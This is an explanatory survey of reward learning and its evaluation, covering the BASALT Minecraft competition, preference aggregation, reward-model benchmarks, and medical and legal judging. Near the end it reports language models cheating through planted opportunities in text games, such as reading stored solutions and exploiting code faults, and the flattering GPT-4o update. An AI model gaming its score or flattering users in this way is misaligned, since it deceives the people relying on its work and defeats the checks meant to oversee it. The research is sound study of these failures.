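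Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, explain why the usual games are poor tests of learning from feedback. In many Atari games, a player who does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so an agent that only seeks out unfamiliar situations can score well without ever seeing the reward. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward at every step reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright for longer earns more of both that reward and the true one. In Minecraft, by contrast, players pursue many different goals, so an agent can infer little from the game alone about which goal the designer has in mind.

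The table follows the instructions for 2022, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, reprint.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a cave and go inside, without digging down from the surface | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a "beautiful waterfall" and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
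| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in at least two animals of one kind next to a village house, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and give a short tour | 12 minutes |

### How TrueSkill works

The organisers turned the raters' choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming. TrueSkill describes each agent's skill by a mean μ, which is the best estimate, and a standard deviation σ, which is the uncertainty. Leaving draws aside, the predicted probability that agent A beats agent B is

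P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² + 2β²)].

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β measures how much an agent's performance varies between matches. With the usual settings, every agent starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3, and β is 4.2. If one new agent beats another, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. If two equally rated agents had standard deviations of 1, the same result would move each mean by only 0.13. The means also move more when the result is surprising.

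For each task, the organisers took each agent's mean, subtracted the average of all the agents' means, and divided the result by the spread of those means, or by 1 if the spread was less than 1. Without that minimum, tiny differences between nearly identical agents could have decided the competition. An agent's final score was the average of its adjusted scores on the four tasks.

### Scripts did better than learned rewards

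The top three teams in 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, while a baseline that only imitated recordings of human players scored −0.21. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that repeating the judging could plausibly have changed the order of the top three. The winning team, KAIROS, wrote much of its agent by hand. A classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images recognised what the agent was looking at, and a program used this to choose the next step. The second-placed team used only imitation.

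The third team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time in all four tasks. But training on this reward model didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out of its entry. To save time, the team had used a program to supply the preferences. The program always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. A model could learn from these rankings to tell skilled play from clumsy play without learning what makes a good waterfall.

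In 2022, two teams trained reward models on preferences between videos. Neither beat the imitation baseline.

| Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Second human player | | 2.43 |
| First human player | | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st place) | Handwritten scripts, with trained detectors for caves, animals and flat ground | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd place) | Finds the most similar moment in a human recording and copies the actions | 0.13 |
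| Baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation plus a reward model | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation plus a reward model | −0.38 |
| Random agent | | −1.35 |

GoUp was further behind the weaker human player than it was ahead of the baseline. The results are only weak evidence against reward learning, because the rules allowed each finalist at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one modest graphics processor. They do show that leaving out the reward formula doesn't force teams to learn a reward. A team that understood the instructions could program much of the solution by hand. The organisers gave research prizes to KAIROS and KABasalt partly because the leaderboard didn't favour the work they wanted to encourage.

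### What the raters noticed

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released the raters' answers from 2022 in *BEDD*, along with 361 hours of recordings of people doing the four tasks. The 65 raters spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes on each comparison. A researcher with a new agent can compare it with the recorded agents without paying for all of this judging again.

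Besides choosing a winner, raters explained their choice and answered separate questions, such as which player seemed more human or did less harm. These answers give more detail than a single score. For example, GoUp created waterfalls nearly as often as people did, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. No algorithm did better than the human players on any question.

Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check that raters are answering sensibly. It should score badly on everything except avoiding harm, because an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages a village. For the same reason, ranking agents by harm alone would favour useless ones.

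### Newer agents on the same tasks

The best recent results come from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, Mirror, has a video model that learned from recordings of human players to predict what a successful player would see next. A second model works out which key presses and mouse movements would produce that view. It learns this without any reward, by trying to follow the predicted videos during five hours of play. In another version, the second model learns from recordings that include people's key presses.

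| Task | Mirror, own practice | Mirror, recorded key presses | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 82% | 91% | 36% | 95% |
| MakeWaterfall | 36% | 45% | 36% | 100% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror is now close to people at finding caves, but no learned agent in the comparison completed a pen or a house. Each task has 11 official test worlds, and the agents' percentages all match a whole number of worlds out of 11, so the gap between 82% and 91% is probably a single world.

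These success rates can differ a lot from human rankings. GoUp's scripts built a house in 91% of runs, close to the human rate, but the raters in 2022 scored its houses 1.11 and the human players' houses about 2.3. *MineExplorer* (2026), a newer Minecraft benchmark, compared its automatic milestones with human ratings on a five-point scale. Runs that passed every milestone averaged close to 4, and runs that passed none averaged below 3. Automatic checks like these can separate success from failure, but they are less useful for judging whether a waterfall is beautiful.

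### A ranking with nothing at risk

In BASALT, raters judge agents from the same description that the teams received, so the experimenter doesn't need a hidden formula for qualities such as a waterfall's beauty. But the stakes are low, because mistakes in Minecraft, such as drowning, cause no real harm. The instruction not to harm the village is the closest the tasks come to a safety requirement. It rules out attacking villagers, damaging their houses and stealing their animals. In the overall ranking, raters had to weigh any such damage together with everything else in a single choice.

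A ranking also can't show whether any agent is good enough. Even if every agent set fire to the village in at least half of its runs, one of them would still come first. The scores depend on which other agents enter, too. Suppose three agents have TrueSkill means of 20, 25 and 30, so the middle one scores 0. If a fourth agent with a mean of 5 joins, the middle agent's score rises to about 0.5 without any change in its behaviour. Shah and colleagues warn in their retrospective that this makes scores from different years hard to compare.

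Ratings also don't distinguish disagreement among raters from a near tie. If half the raters prefer tall waterfalls and half prefer wide ones, an agent that builds tall ones and an agent that builds wide ones will get similar ratings, just as they would if every rater thought them equally good. The 2021 proposal acknowledges in a footnote that learning from feedback can match one person's judgement but doesn't settle what to do when people reasonably disagree.

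### The knife, the cat and the stove

BASALT's organisers had time to write down what mattered to them, but someone teaching a robot by demonstration can easily neglect something important because it is hard to attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies how a robot could notice what the person neglected and ask about it.

In one of their tasks, a robot arm carries a knife through a kitchen with a hot stove and a cat. The distances to the stove and the cat matter, as does whether the blade points at the cat, but the distances to a mug, a toy brick and a Rubik's cube don't. Suppose the person demonstrating keeps the knife away from the stove and points it away from the cat, but ignores how close it gets to the cat. An ordinary learner may conclude that the distance to the cat is unimportant.

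The method first sorts the features into those the person neglected, those irrelevant to the task, and the rest. A statistical test on the demonstrations identifies the neglected features, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot then updates its beliefs about how much each feature matters. It keeps what it learned about the stove, discards what it learned about the cat's distance, and assumes that the mug has almost no effect on the reward. Next, it looks for the pair of routes whose comparison would be most informative. Because only the cat's distance is still uncertain, the routes it chooses tend to differ in how close they pass to the cat. The robot can also tell the person which feature to concentrate on.

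Discarding the old estimate can make a large difference. Suppose the careless demonstrations suggest a weight of −0.2 for distance from the cat, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which means the robot slightly prefers to be near it. The person's first few answers suggest a weight of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the robot combines the two in proportion to their precision, it gets

(100 × −0.2 + 25 × 0.8) / 125 = 0,

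so it ignores the cat. If it discards the first estimate, it gets 0.8.

Merker and colleagues ran their main comparison in two simulated tasks, carrying a kitchen utensil and a cup of coffee. They measured the true reward of the routes that the learned reward ranked highest. Averaged over 20 set-ups, the method did 13.0% better than standard questioning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. They used a real robot arm for the knife task, but ran the reward learning offline on routes from a simulated copy of the kitchen.

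The researchers also tested the coffee task with 12 people, who each answered ten questions per task. The adjusted beliefs and the hints about what to look at both improved the learned reward significantly, and using them together worked better than using either alone. But the researchers told participants what objective to pursue and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show that the robot can discover what people forgot.

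The robot can only ask about features on its list, so if nobody lists the cat, no question will mention it. If the language model wrongly labels the cat as irrelevant, the robot starts with a fairly strong prior that the cat doesn't matter, which could be worse than starting with no prior.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, the hints helped at first, but performance declined as the questions continued. If a person considers only the cat, their answers don't show how much closer to the stove the knife may go to keep away from the cat, and safety often depends on such trade-offs. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature in the hint, and another preferred to balance all the features.

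Participants compared simulated routes because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be dangerous. A filter could have removed the dangerous routes, but then people would have seen only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite other research finding that reward models trained only on acceptable behaviour overrate behaviour that people reject.

### One reward model for two groups

Asking people more questions can fix an oversight, but it won't make them want the same thing. Suppose half of a self-driving taxi's passengers love the motorway and half love country lanes. The values below are illustrative.

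| Route | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Country lanes | −1 | 10 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Ring road | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Ring road with a pointless detour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |

A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons will rank the ring road first, although it is nobody's favourite and its average value is less than a quarter of the motorway's. The ring road wins because it beats the detour every time, while each of the favourites loses to the detour half the time. Without the detour, which nobody wants, the other three would tie.

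Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard method works this way in general. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that raters choose an option over the others. The Borda count is a voting rule under which voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, so raters may have a reason to do the same.

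Their main example shows how a reward model can miss a minority's strong preference. A chatbot advises school pupils on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, but poorer users need to know about it. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. Including it raises the average score by 3.2 points, yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to prefer answers without it.

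The comparisons would look the same if the poorer users gained only 2 points, in which case including the information would lower value by 0.4 points on average. A choice between two options shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They point out that giving less weight to extreme values isn't always bad, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the standard method ranks options by average value if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way. Ordinary slips of attention may roughly meet this condition, but differences in income don't.

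Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each option instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that people are judging by different standards. They tested this on a public set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. Some raters had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, but the reward model wasn't given these instructions. In one version of the method, the options themselves explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were mixed, so the method had detected the conflict.

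Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the range to make the reward model more cautious. They scored each answer by a value near the bottom of its range, so an answer that some raters would strongly reject got a low score. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The cautious version did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

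Real people supplied these labels, but the disagreement came from two sets of instructions, not from two groups with different values. The cautious score also protects only some minorities. Suppose leaving out the grant is worth 0 to everyone, while including it is worth −1 to some people and 20 to others. The cautious score uses the −1, so the chatbot still leaves the grant out.

### A crowd that agrees about safety

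People who want different things may still agree about what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each user's reward has a personal part, such as where to go, and a shared part that subtracts a large penalty K for anything unsafe. If a trajectory has L steps and the personal part is never worth more than r per step in either direction, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one as long as

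K > 2 × L × r.

With 50 steps worth at most 1 point each, a penalty above 100 ensures that a single reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons from the whole crowd will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

The same reward model also learns the majority's personal tastes. In one test, a simulated agent had to stay out of forbidden areas, and users who wanted it to stand still supplied ten times as much data as users who wanted it to run. The reward model ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, but it also gave too much reward for standing still. Adding this reward to a new task that involved running would produce a safe agent that was reluctant to run.

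Lin and Brown therefore infer the different types of user from the comparisons and learn a way of behaving that suits each type, rather than reusing the reward. For a new task, the agent can only switch between these ways of behaving. Because all of them avoid what the crowd considers unsafe, their combinations should mostly avoid it too.

They tested this on six simulated tasks. The table gives averages. Task reward is shown as a share of what an agent that knew the true safety rule could earn, and safety violations as a share of those by an agent that ignored safety.

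| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | 146% | 100% |
| Adds the crowd's reward to the task reward, with equal weight | 82% | 5% |
| Combines learned behaviours, first version | 93% | 3% |
| Combines learned behaviours, second version | 92% | 2% |
| Knows the true safety rule | 100% | 1% |

When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the new method's scores dropped by less than 0.02, while the scores from adding the rewards dropped by at least 0.1. One poor result doesn't show in the averages. On a task called Reach, the first version still committed 17% of the violations, more than the 10% from adding the rewards.

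Formulas generated all the preferences in these tasks, and every simulated user had the same safety rule. The experiment therefore tests disagreement about goals but not about danger. Real people disagree about danger too. Kazantzidis and colleagues' two labellers, for example, differed over whether a car driving along the edge of the road was safe. Randomly flipping some of the preferences led to more violations, so the method might not fully preserve a safety rule that only most of the crowd accepted.

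### A separate reward for each teacher

*LEMUR* learns a separate reward model for each teacher and trains several policies, each weighting the teachers differently. Each person can then pick the policy they like best.

The main tests used scripted teachers with conflicting goals, such as running fast and running slowly to save energy. Agents trained on the pooled answers or on the average of the separate reward models made little progress. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the teachers' true rewards. This comparison favours LEMUR because each teacher's score came from whichever policy served that teacher best. LEMUR had six policies to offer, while the pooled methods had only one, which couldn't make the robot run both fast and slowly.

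A fairer comparison is with another method that has six policies. On a standard measure of how good and how varied a set of policies is, LEMUR clearly beat this method in one of four environments, and the differences in the other three were within the margin of error. The only human labels came from the researchers themselves, who followed assigned objectives, so it is unclear how well LEMUR works with people who disagree for their own reasons.

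Offering a choice of policies works well for a taxi, where each passenger can take a different route. It doesn't settle a disagreement about lockdown rules, because everyone in a city has to live under the same ones. LEMUR can show what each side would give up under each policy, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### Counting moral violations in text games

BASALT's raters chose a winner, but a safety test also needs to record what an agent did wrong on the way to winning. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games in which the player chooses what happens next, measures an agent's success separately from its wrongdoing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that professional authors wrote the stories for entertainment, so moral dilemmas come up naturally and the right choice is often unclear.

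The game awards points and achievements for reaching its goals. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes three further measures: power-seeking, disutility (harm to people's wellbeing) and ethical violations. The 13 kinds of violation include killing, deception, betrayal, stealing and spying. Researchers can compare an agent's total violations over a whole game with its points to see how much it gains by behaving badly. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, for example, a method for restraining an agent cut violations from 30.0% to 8.2% in the game *Pendragon Rising* while keeping 76% of the reward.

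*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that each choice always leads to the same scene, so researchers can look up the scene's fixed labels without asking anyone. This makes tests easy to run and repeat, but the scores depend on who made the labels. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses what it calls gold-standard labels, which combine the annotations of several experts. In the *Pendragon Rising* test, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided what counted as a violation, so the agent improved by that model's standards, which a reader may not share.

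The list of violations also reflects a moral view. Suppose one player tells three lies to hide a refugee from soldiers, and another hands the refugee over. A simple count makes the second player look better, with one betrayal against three deceptions. The disutility score might reverse that ranking, since it measures harm rather than broken rules. The consequentialist and the deontologist at the railway switch disagree in the same way. MACHIAVELLI lets a researcher see both results but doesn't determine which should count for more, and combining several experts' labels into one removes the evidence of where they disagreed.

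## Reward models for language assistants, in benchmarks and in use

No formula can score most of a language assistant's answers, so developers test its reward model on labelled comparisons. Each item in a benchmark has a prompt and two answers, one of which people or another AI model have marked as better. The reward model passes an item if it gives that answer the higher score, so random guessing would pass about half the time. These tests take little compute because they don't require training an assistant.

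Accuracy on such pairs ignores the size of the score difference and the severity of a mistake. A better answer that scores 0.01 points higher counts the same as one that scores 10 points higher, and misranking two decent recipes counts the same as ranking a lethal dose above a safe one. Because a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret, high accuracy guarantees little about the trained assistant, but it might still predict how good the assistant will be.

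### Does accuracy predict a better assistant?

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts. It covers 37 kinds of request for help and 12 kinds of harmful request. It also has a *best-of-N* test, in which the reward model must score one good answer above every worse answer on a list. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with independent mistakes, would pass a list with two worse answers only 64% of the time.

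To test whether RMB scores predict how well reward models choose answers, the researchers had the models pick the best of five answers to each prompt, then graded the chosen answers on other benchmarks. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB tended to choose better answers. Scores on RMB's best-of-N test generally predicted the quality of the chosen answers better than scores on its pairwise test, while scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, predicted it poorly.

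But choosing among five answers is mild optimisation, because it can make any given answer at most five times as likely. A harmful answer that the assistant would give once in a million tries would still appear at most five times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make a rare answer common. Zhou and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning because it is slow and unstable.

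Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) did test this in *R-Align*. They trained two copies of the same small assistant, each with a different reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on three benchmarks, and how often its correct choices came with reasoning that missed the real difference between the answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct but badly reasoned, Qwen3-14B | Correct but badly reasoned, RRM-32B |
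|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and general ability, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, which a developer could not have predicted from the accuracy scores.

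In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly scores the sympathetic answer above the clinical one, but its explanation wrongly credits the bulleted list. An assistant trained on rewards given for that reason may learn to write lists.

Lai and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 between the accuracy of the reward models they tested and the quality of the trained assistant. When they counted a choice as correct only if the reasoning was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because they compared only a few related reward models, whose accuracies on HelpSteer3 all fell between 73% and 76%. Differences that small can't predict much. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, also wrote most of the reference reasoning and graded the reward models against it. But the two training runs don't depend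 on these correlations, and they show that equally accurate reward models can lead to opposite results.

Other researchers have reported a closer link. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes PPE as a reliable benchmark because its designers found a strong correlation between its scores and the performance of trained assistants. Lai and colleagues reply that the PPE experiment trained assistants on a fixed set of answers. An assistant that produces no new answers during training has less opportunity to find the reward model's mistakes. They add that scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) predicted best-of-N results well but often failed to predict reinforcement learning results.

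Two more papers tried to improve the prediction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' tastes. Its rankings correlated at 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. The reported values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and if so, 0.37 could easily be chance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to the ranking mistakes that do the most damage during training. This weighting usually predicted the assistant's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

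### When the label itself is doubtful

Accuracy also depends on the labels. GPT-4 labelled the answers in RMB, and people who judged a sample of 200 pairs agreed with it about 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. A reward model that predicted those people's judgments perfectly would score about 75% on helpfulness. The best model scored 84%, so it agreed with GPT-4 more often than those people did.

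*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines a small open-source reward model and the popular public dataset it was trained on, which contains 160,800 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26% of pairs, the trained model still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. Revel and colleagues call this *alignment resistance*.

The paper's abstract describes the 26% as cases where an AI labeller disagreed with the human preferences, but the results give it as a share of all pairs. The 26% consists of 18% that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on the data, and 8% that it got right before but wrong afterwards. These pairs are from its own training data, where a model normally does best.

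The AI labeller, GPT-4 Turbo, judged separately whether each answer was helpful and harmless. It found no difference between the two answers in 73% of pairs. When it preferred one answer, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right throughout, but in only 34% of those the reward model got wrong throughout. If the ties were spread evenly, these figures imply that the reward model disagreed with the human label in about 54% of the disputed pairs and 14% of the undisputed ones.

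Many of the failures may therefore come from ambiguous or mistaken labels. Revel and colleagues checked pairs by hand and often couldn't tell the answers apart. The reward model was also more likely to fail to match the human label when the rejected answer had good qualities, such as being harmless, or the chosen answer had bad ones, such as being sexually explicit. But two AI models can agree because they share a bias, and the reward model clearly made some of the errors itself. When the researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%, partly because some rejected answers now sounded more positive.

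A reward model that scores 74% might fail on a quarter of clear cases, or it might get every clear case right and guess on the other half, where people would guess too. Removing the ambiguous pairs makes the score easier to interpret, but the test then no longer covers the cases where the objective is unclear.

### Legal answers

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a marking scheme for each task, and a program or an AI model scored the answers. The researchers kept a pair only if a person who checked it agreed with the automatic result. When people rechecked 5% of the final pairs without seeing the earlier labels, agreement was only about 79%.

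The strongest general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose the better answer 86.9% of the time. The best purpose-built reward model, trained on general preferences and not on law, did so 78.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that such reward models transfer less reliably to legal work than strong general models do.

Much of that gap may come from size, since the best purpose-built models have only about 8 billion parameters. They should be compared with the general models they were built from. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7%, while two reward models based on it scored 78.1% and 78.3%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4%, and three reward models based on it scored between 67.0% and 70.9%. Training on general preferences therefore seems to help slightly with law, but less than using a far stronger model.

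Legal training didn't guarantee good judgement either. LegalOne-8B, a legal model, scored 83.5% on legal knowledge but 54.8% on legal writing, which is close to chance. Solving a legal problem and judging someone else's solution seem to be partly separate skills.

Giving the models a reference answer raised scores substantially, to 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 77.8% to 86.1% for Qwen3-14B. This works for a question about which statute applies, but if two good lawyers would advise a client differently, someone would first have to decide whose answer to use as the reference. The benchmark contains few such questions, because Huang and colleagues preferred tasks with clear criteria and discarded pairs on which the person and the automatic score disagreed.

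### Medical answers

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark in which licensed physicians checked every answer against a marking scheme specific to the question. Its 5,505 comparisons separate proficiency (mainly accuracy and completeness), excellence (such as empathy) and safety.

| Model | Accuracy on proficiency | Accuracy on safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 77.4% |
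| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 80.0% |
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, a general reward model | 79.4% | 60.4% |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B, a medical reward model | 77.2% | 53.0% |
| ProMedical-RM, Geng and colleagues' own | 90.3% | 87.4% |

Every model was worse at judging safety than proficiency, and the medical reward model was barely better than chance. Only 230 of the comparisons concern safety, so each safety figure has a margin of error of about four to six points. An average over all 5,505 comparisons would have hidden the weakness almost completely, because only 4% of them concern safety.

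ProMedical-RM did best on safety, but it had an advantage, because its training data came from the same process as the benchmark. Even so, it missed about 13% of the safety violations, while GPT-5 missed 26%. Geng and colleagues use its scores to train an assistant with a reward of the form

reward = quality − λ × (number of safety violations),

where λ is at least as large as the highest possible quality score. An excellent answer with one violation then earns no more than a useless but safe one. This prevents the assistant from trading safety for quality, but only for violations the reward model notices.

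*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, used 1,026 questions about medical images, with labels from three general practitioners. The best of 32 models agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time, and those specialised in medicine scored between 51% and 58%. The models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

These benchmarks assume that the physicians' labels identify the better answer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) checked whether clinicians' overall preferences match their own safety ratings. More than 736 clinicians in 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models without knowing which model wrote them, and rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria.

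In 46% of the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, clinicians did not rate the answer they preferred as less harmful than the other. They gave both answers the same harm rating in 42% of comparisons, as they should when both are safe. In the other 4%, they preferred the answer they rated as more harmful. One comparison in 25 is a high rate for a medical test, though it would be low for an ordinary product test.

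Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. This doesn't prove that presentation misled anyone, because the two groups of qualities overlap heavily and doctors have good reason to value a complete answer. The clinicians' most preferred model received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 5.0% for the third most preferred. These rates can't rank the models by safety, because the models didn't all answer the same questions, but they show that a model can rank high in preference and still often give harmful answers.

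Failures were also concentrated in certain fields. Clinicians rated 89.9% of answers about heart traces as inaccurate or harmful, compared with 0.5% of answers about endocrinology. A hospital that looked only at an overall score could choose an assistant that is dangerous in one department despite being excellent in another.

Physicians also disagree with each other. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) compares studies of AI models that grade medical answers. On complex questions of diagnosis and safety, agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 between an AI model and a physician, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between two physicians, on a scale up to 1. Psychotherapists agreed more often in *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark of counselling conversations, where three practitioners all chose the same answer in 84% of 200 sampled pairs. Giving each of the remaining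 pairs a single label discards the disagreement, as does a reward model that averages over raters with different values. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which relies on expert consensus, is hard to apply where medical guidelines are unsettled.

### Planted opportunities to cheat

Pairwise benchmarks use answers that already exist, so they can't show what an assistant will do when it can act and look for ways to raise its score. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, test this in text games such as Wordle and Battleship. They plant opportunities to cheat in files the player can open, and a program records whether the player cheats. As with the bucket in the tomato grid, the designers know in advance what counts as cheating, so they don't need a person or another AI model to judge each game.

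In the test, 12 language models each played three games in a row, with memory of the earlier ones. A series counted as hacked if the model used a planted opportunity at least once.

| Type of opportunity | Average hack rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a stored solution | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| Exploiting a fault in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Reading an opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
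| Altering what an opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Average of all four | 17.2% | 8.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest. Some models had a low rate on one type but a high rate on another. GPT-5.4 never used a stored solution but exploited faults in the code in 28% of series, while Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited faults in 8% but read its opponent's instructions in 34%. With five series per game and only five games containing a faulty program, differences of a few percentage points between models mean little.

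In further experiments with five of the models, hacking generally became more common as the games got harder. Once a model had cheated in a series of Wordle games, it almost always cheated again. A short trial with easy tasks would therefore underestimate the problem.

Roth and colleagues tried instructions that explicitly ruled out hacking, because opening an available file arguably isn't cheating if nobody has forbidden it. Hacking rates fell but didn't reach zero, so an unclear rule explains only part of the behaviour.

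The experiment measures how agents behave under a written score, not a learned reward. It also detects cheating only through the opportunities that its designers planted, so an agent that cheated in another way would count as honest. This is a serious gap for high-stakes use, where the most dangerous exploit may be one that nobody has thought of.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was too sycophantic, and that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

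The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weight can cause this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the honest answer scores higher overall, 1.10 to 1.05. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.12. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI has not published the real ones.

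Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and were uneasy about its tone, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify flattery as a problem. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release checked for it. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

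The user trial could not have been an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. The testers had noticed something that the numbers did not reflect, but had no score to weigh against those numbers.

This case shows that a harmful change in behaviour can pass a large developer's offline tests and please users in a trial. It doesn't show how often that happens, because companies rarely publish such accounts. It also doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison without that signal. Concluding that testers' instincts are generally more reliable than measurements would require knowing how many other updates felt slightly off to testers but turned out to be harmless.
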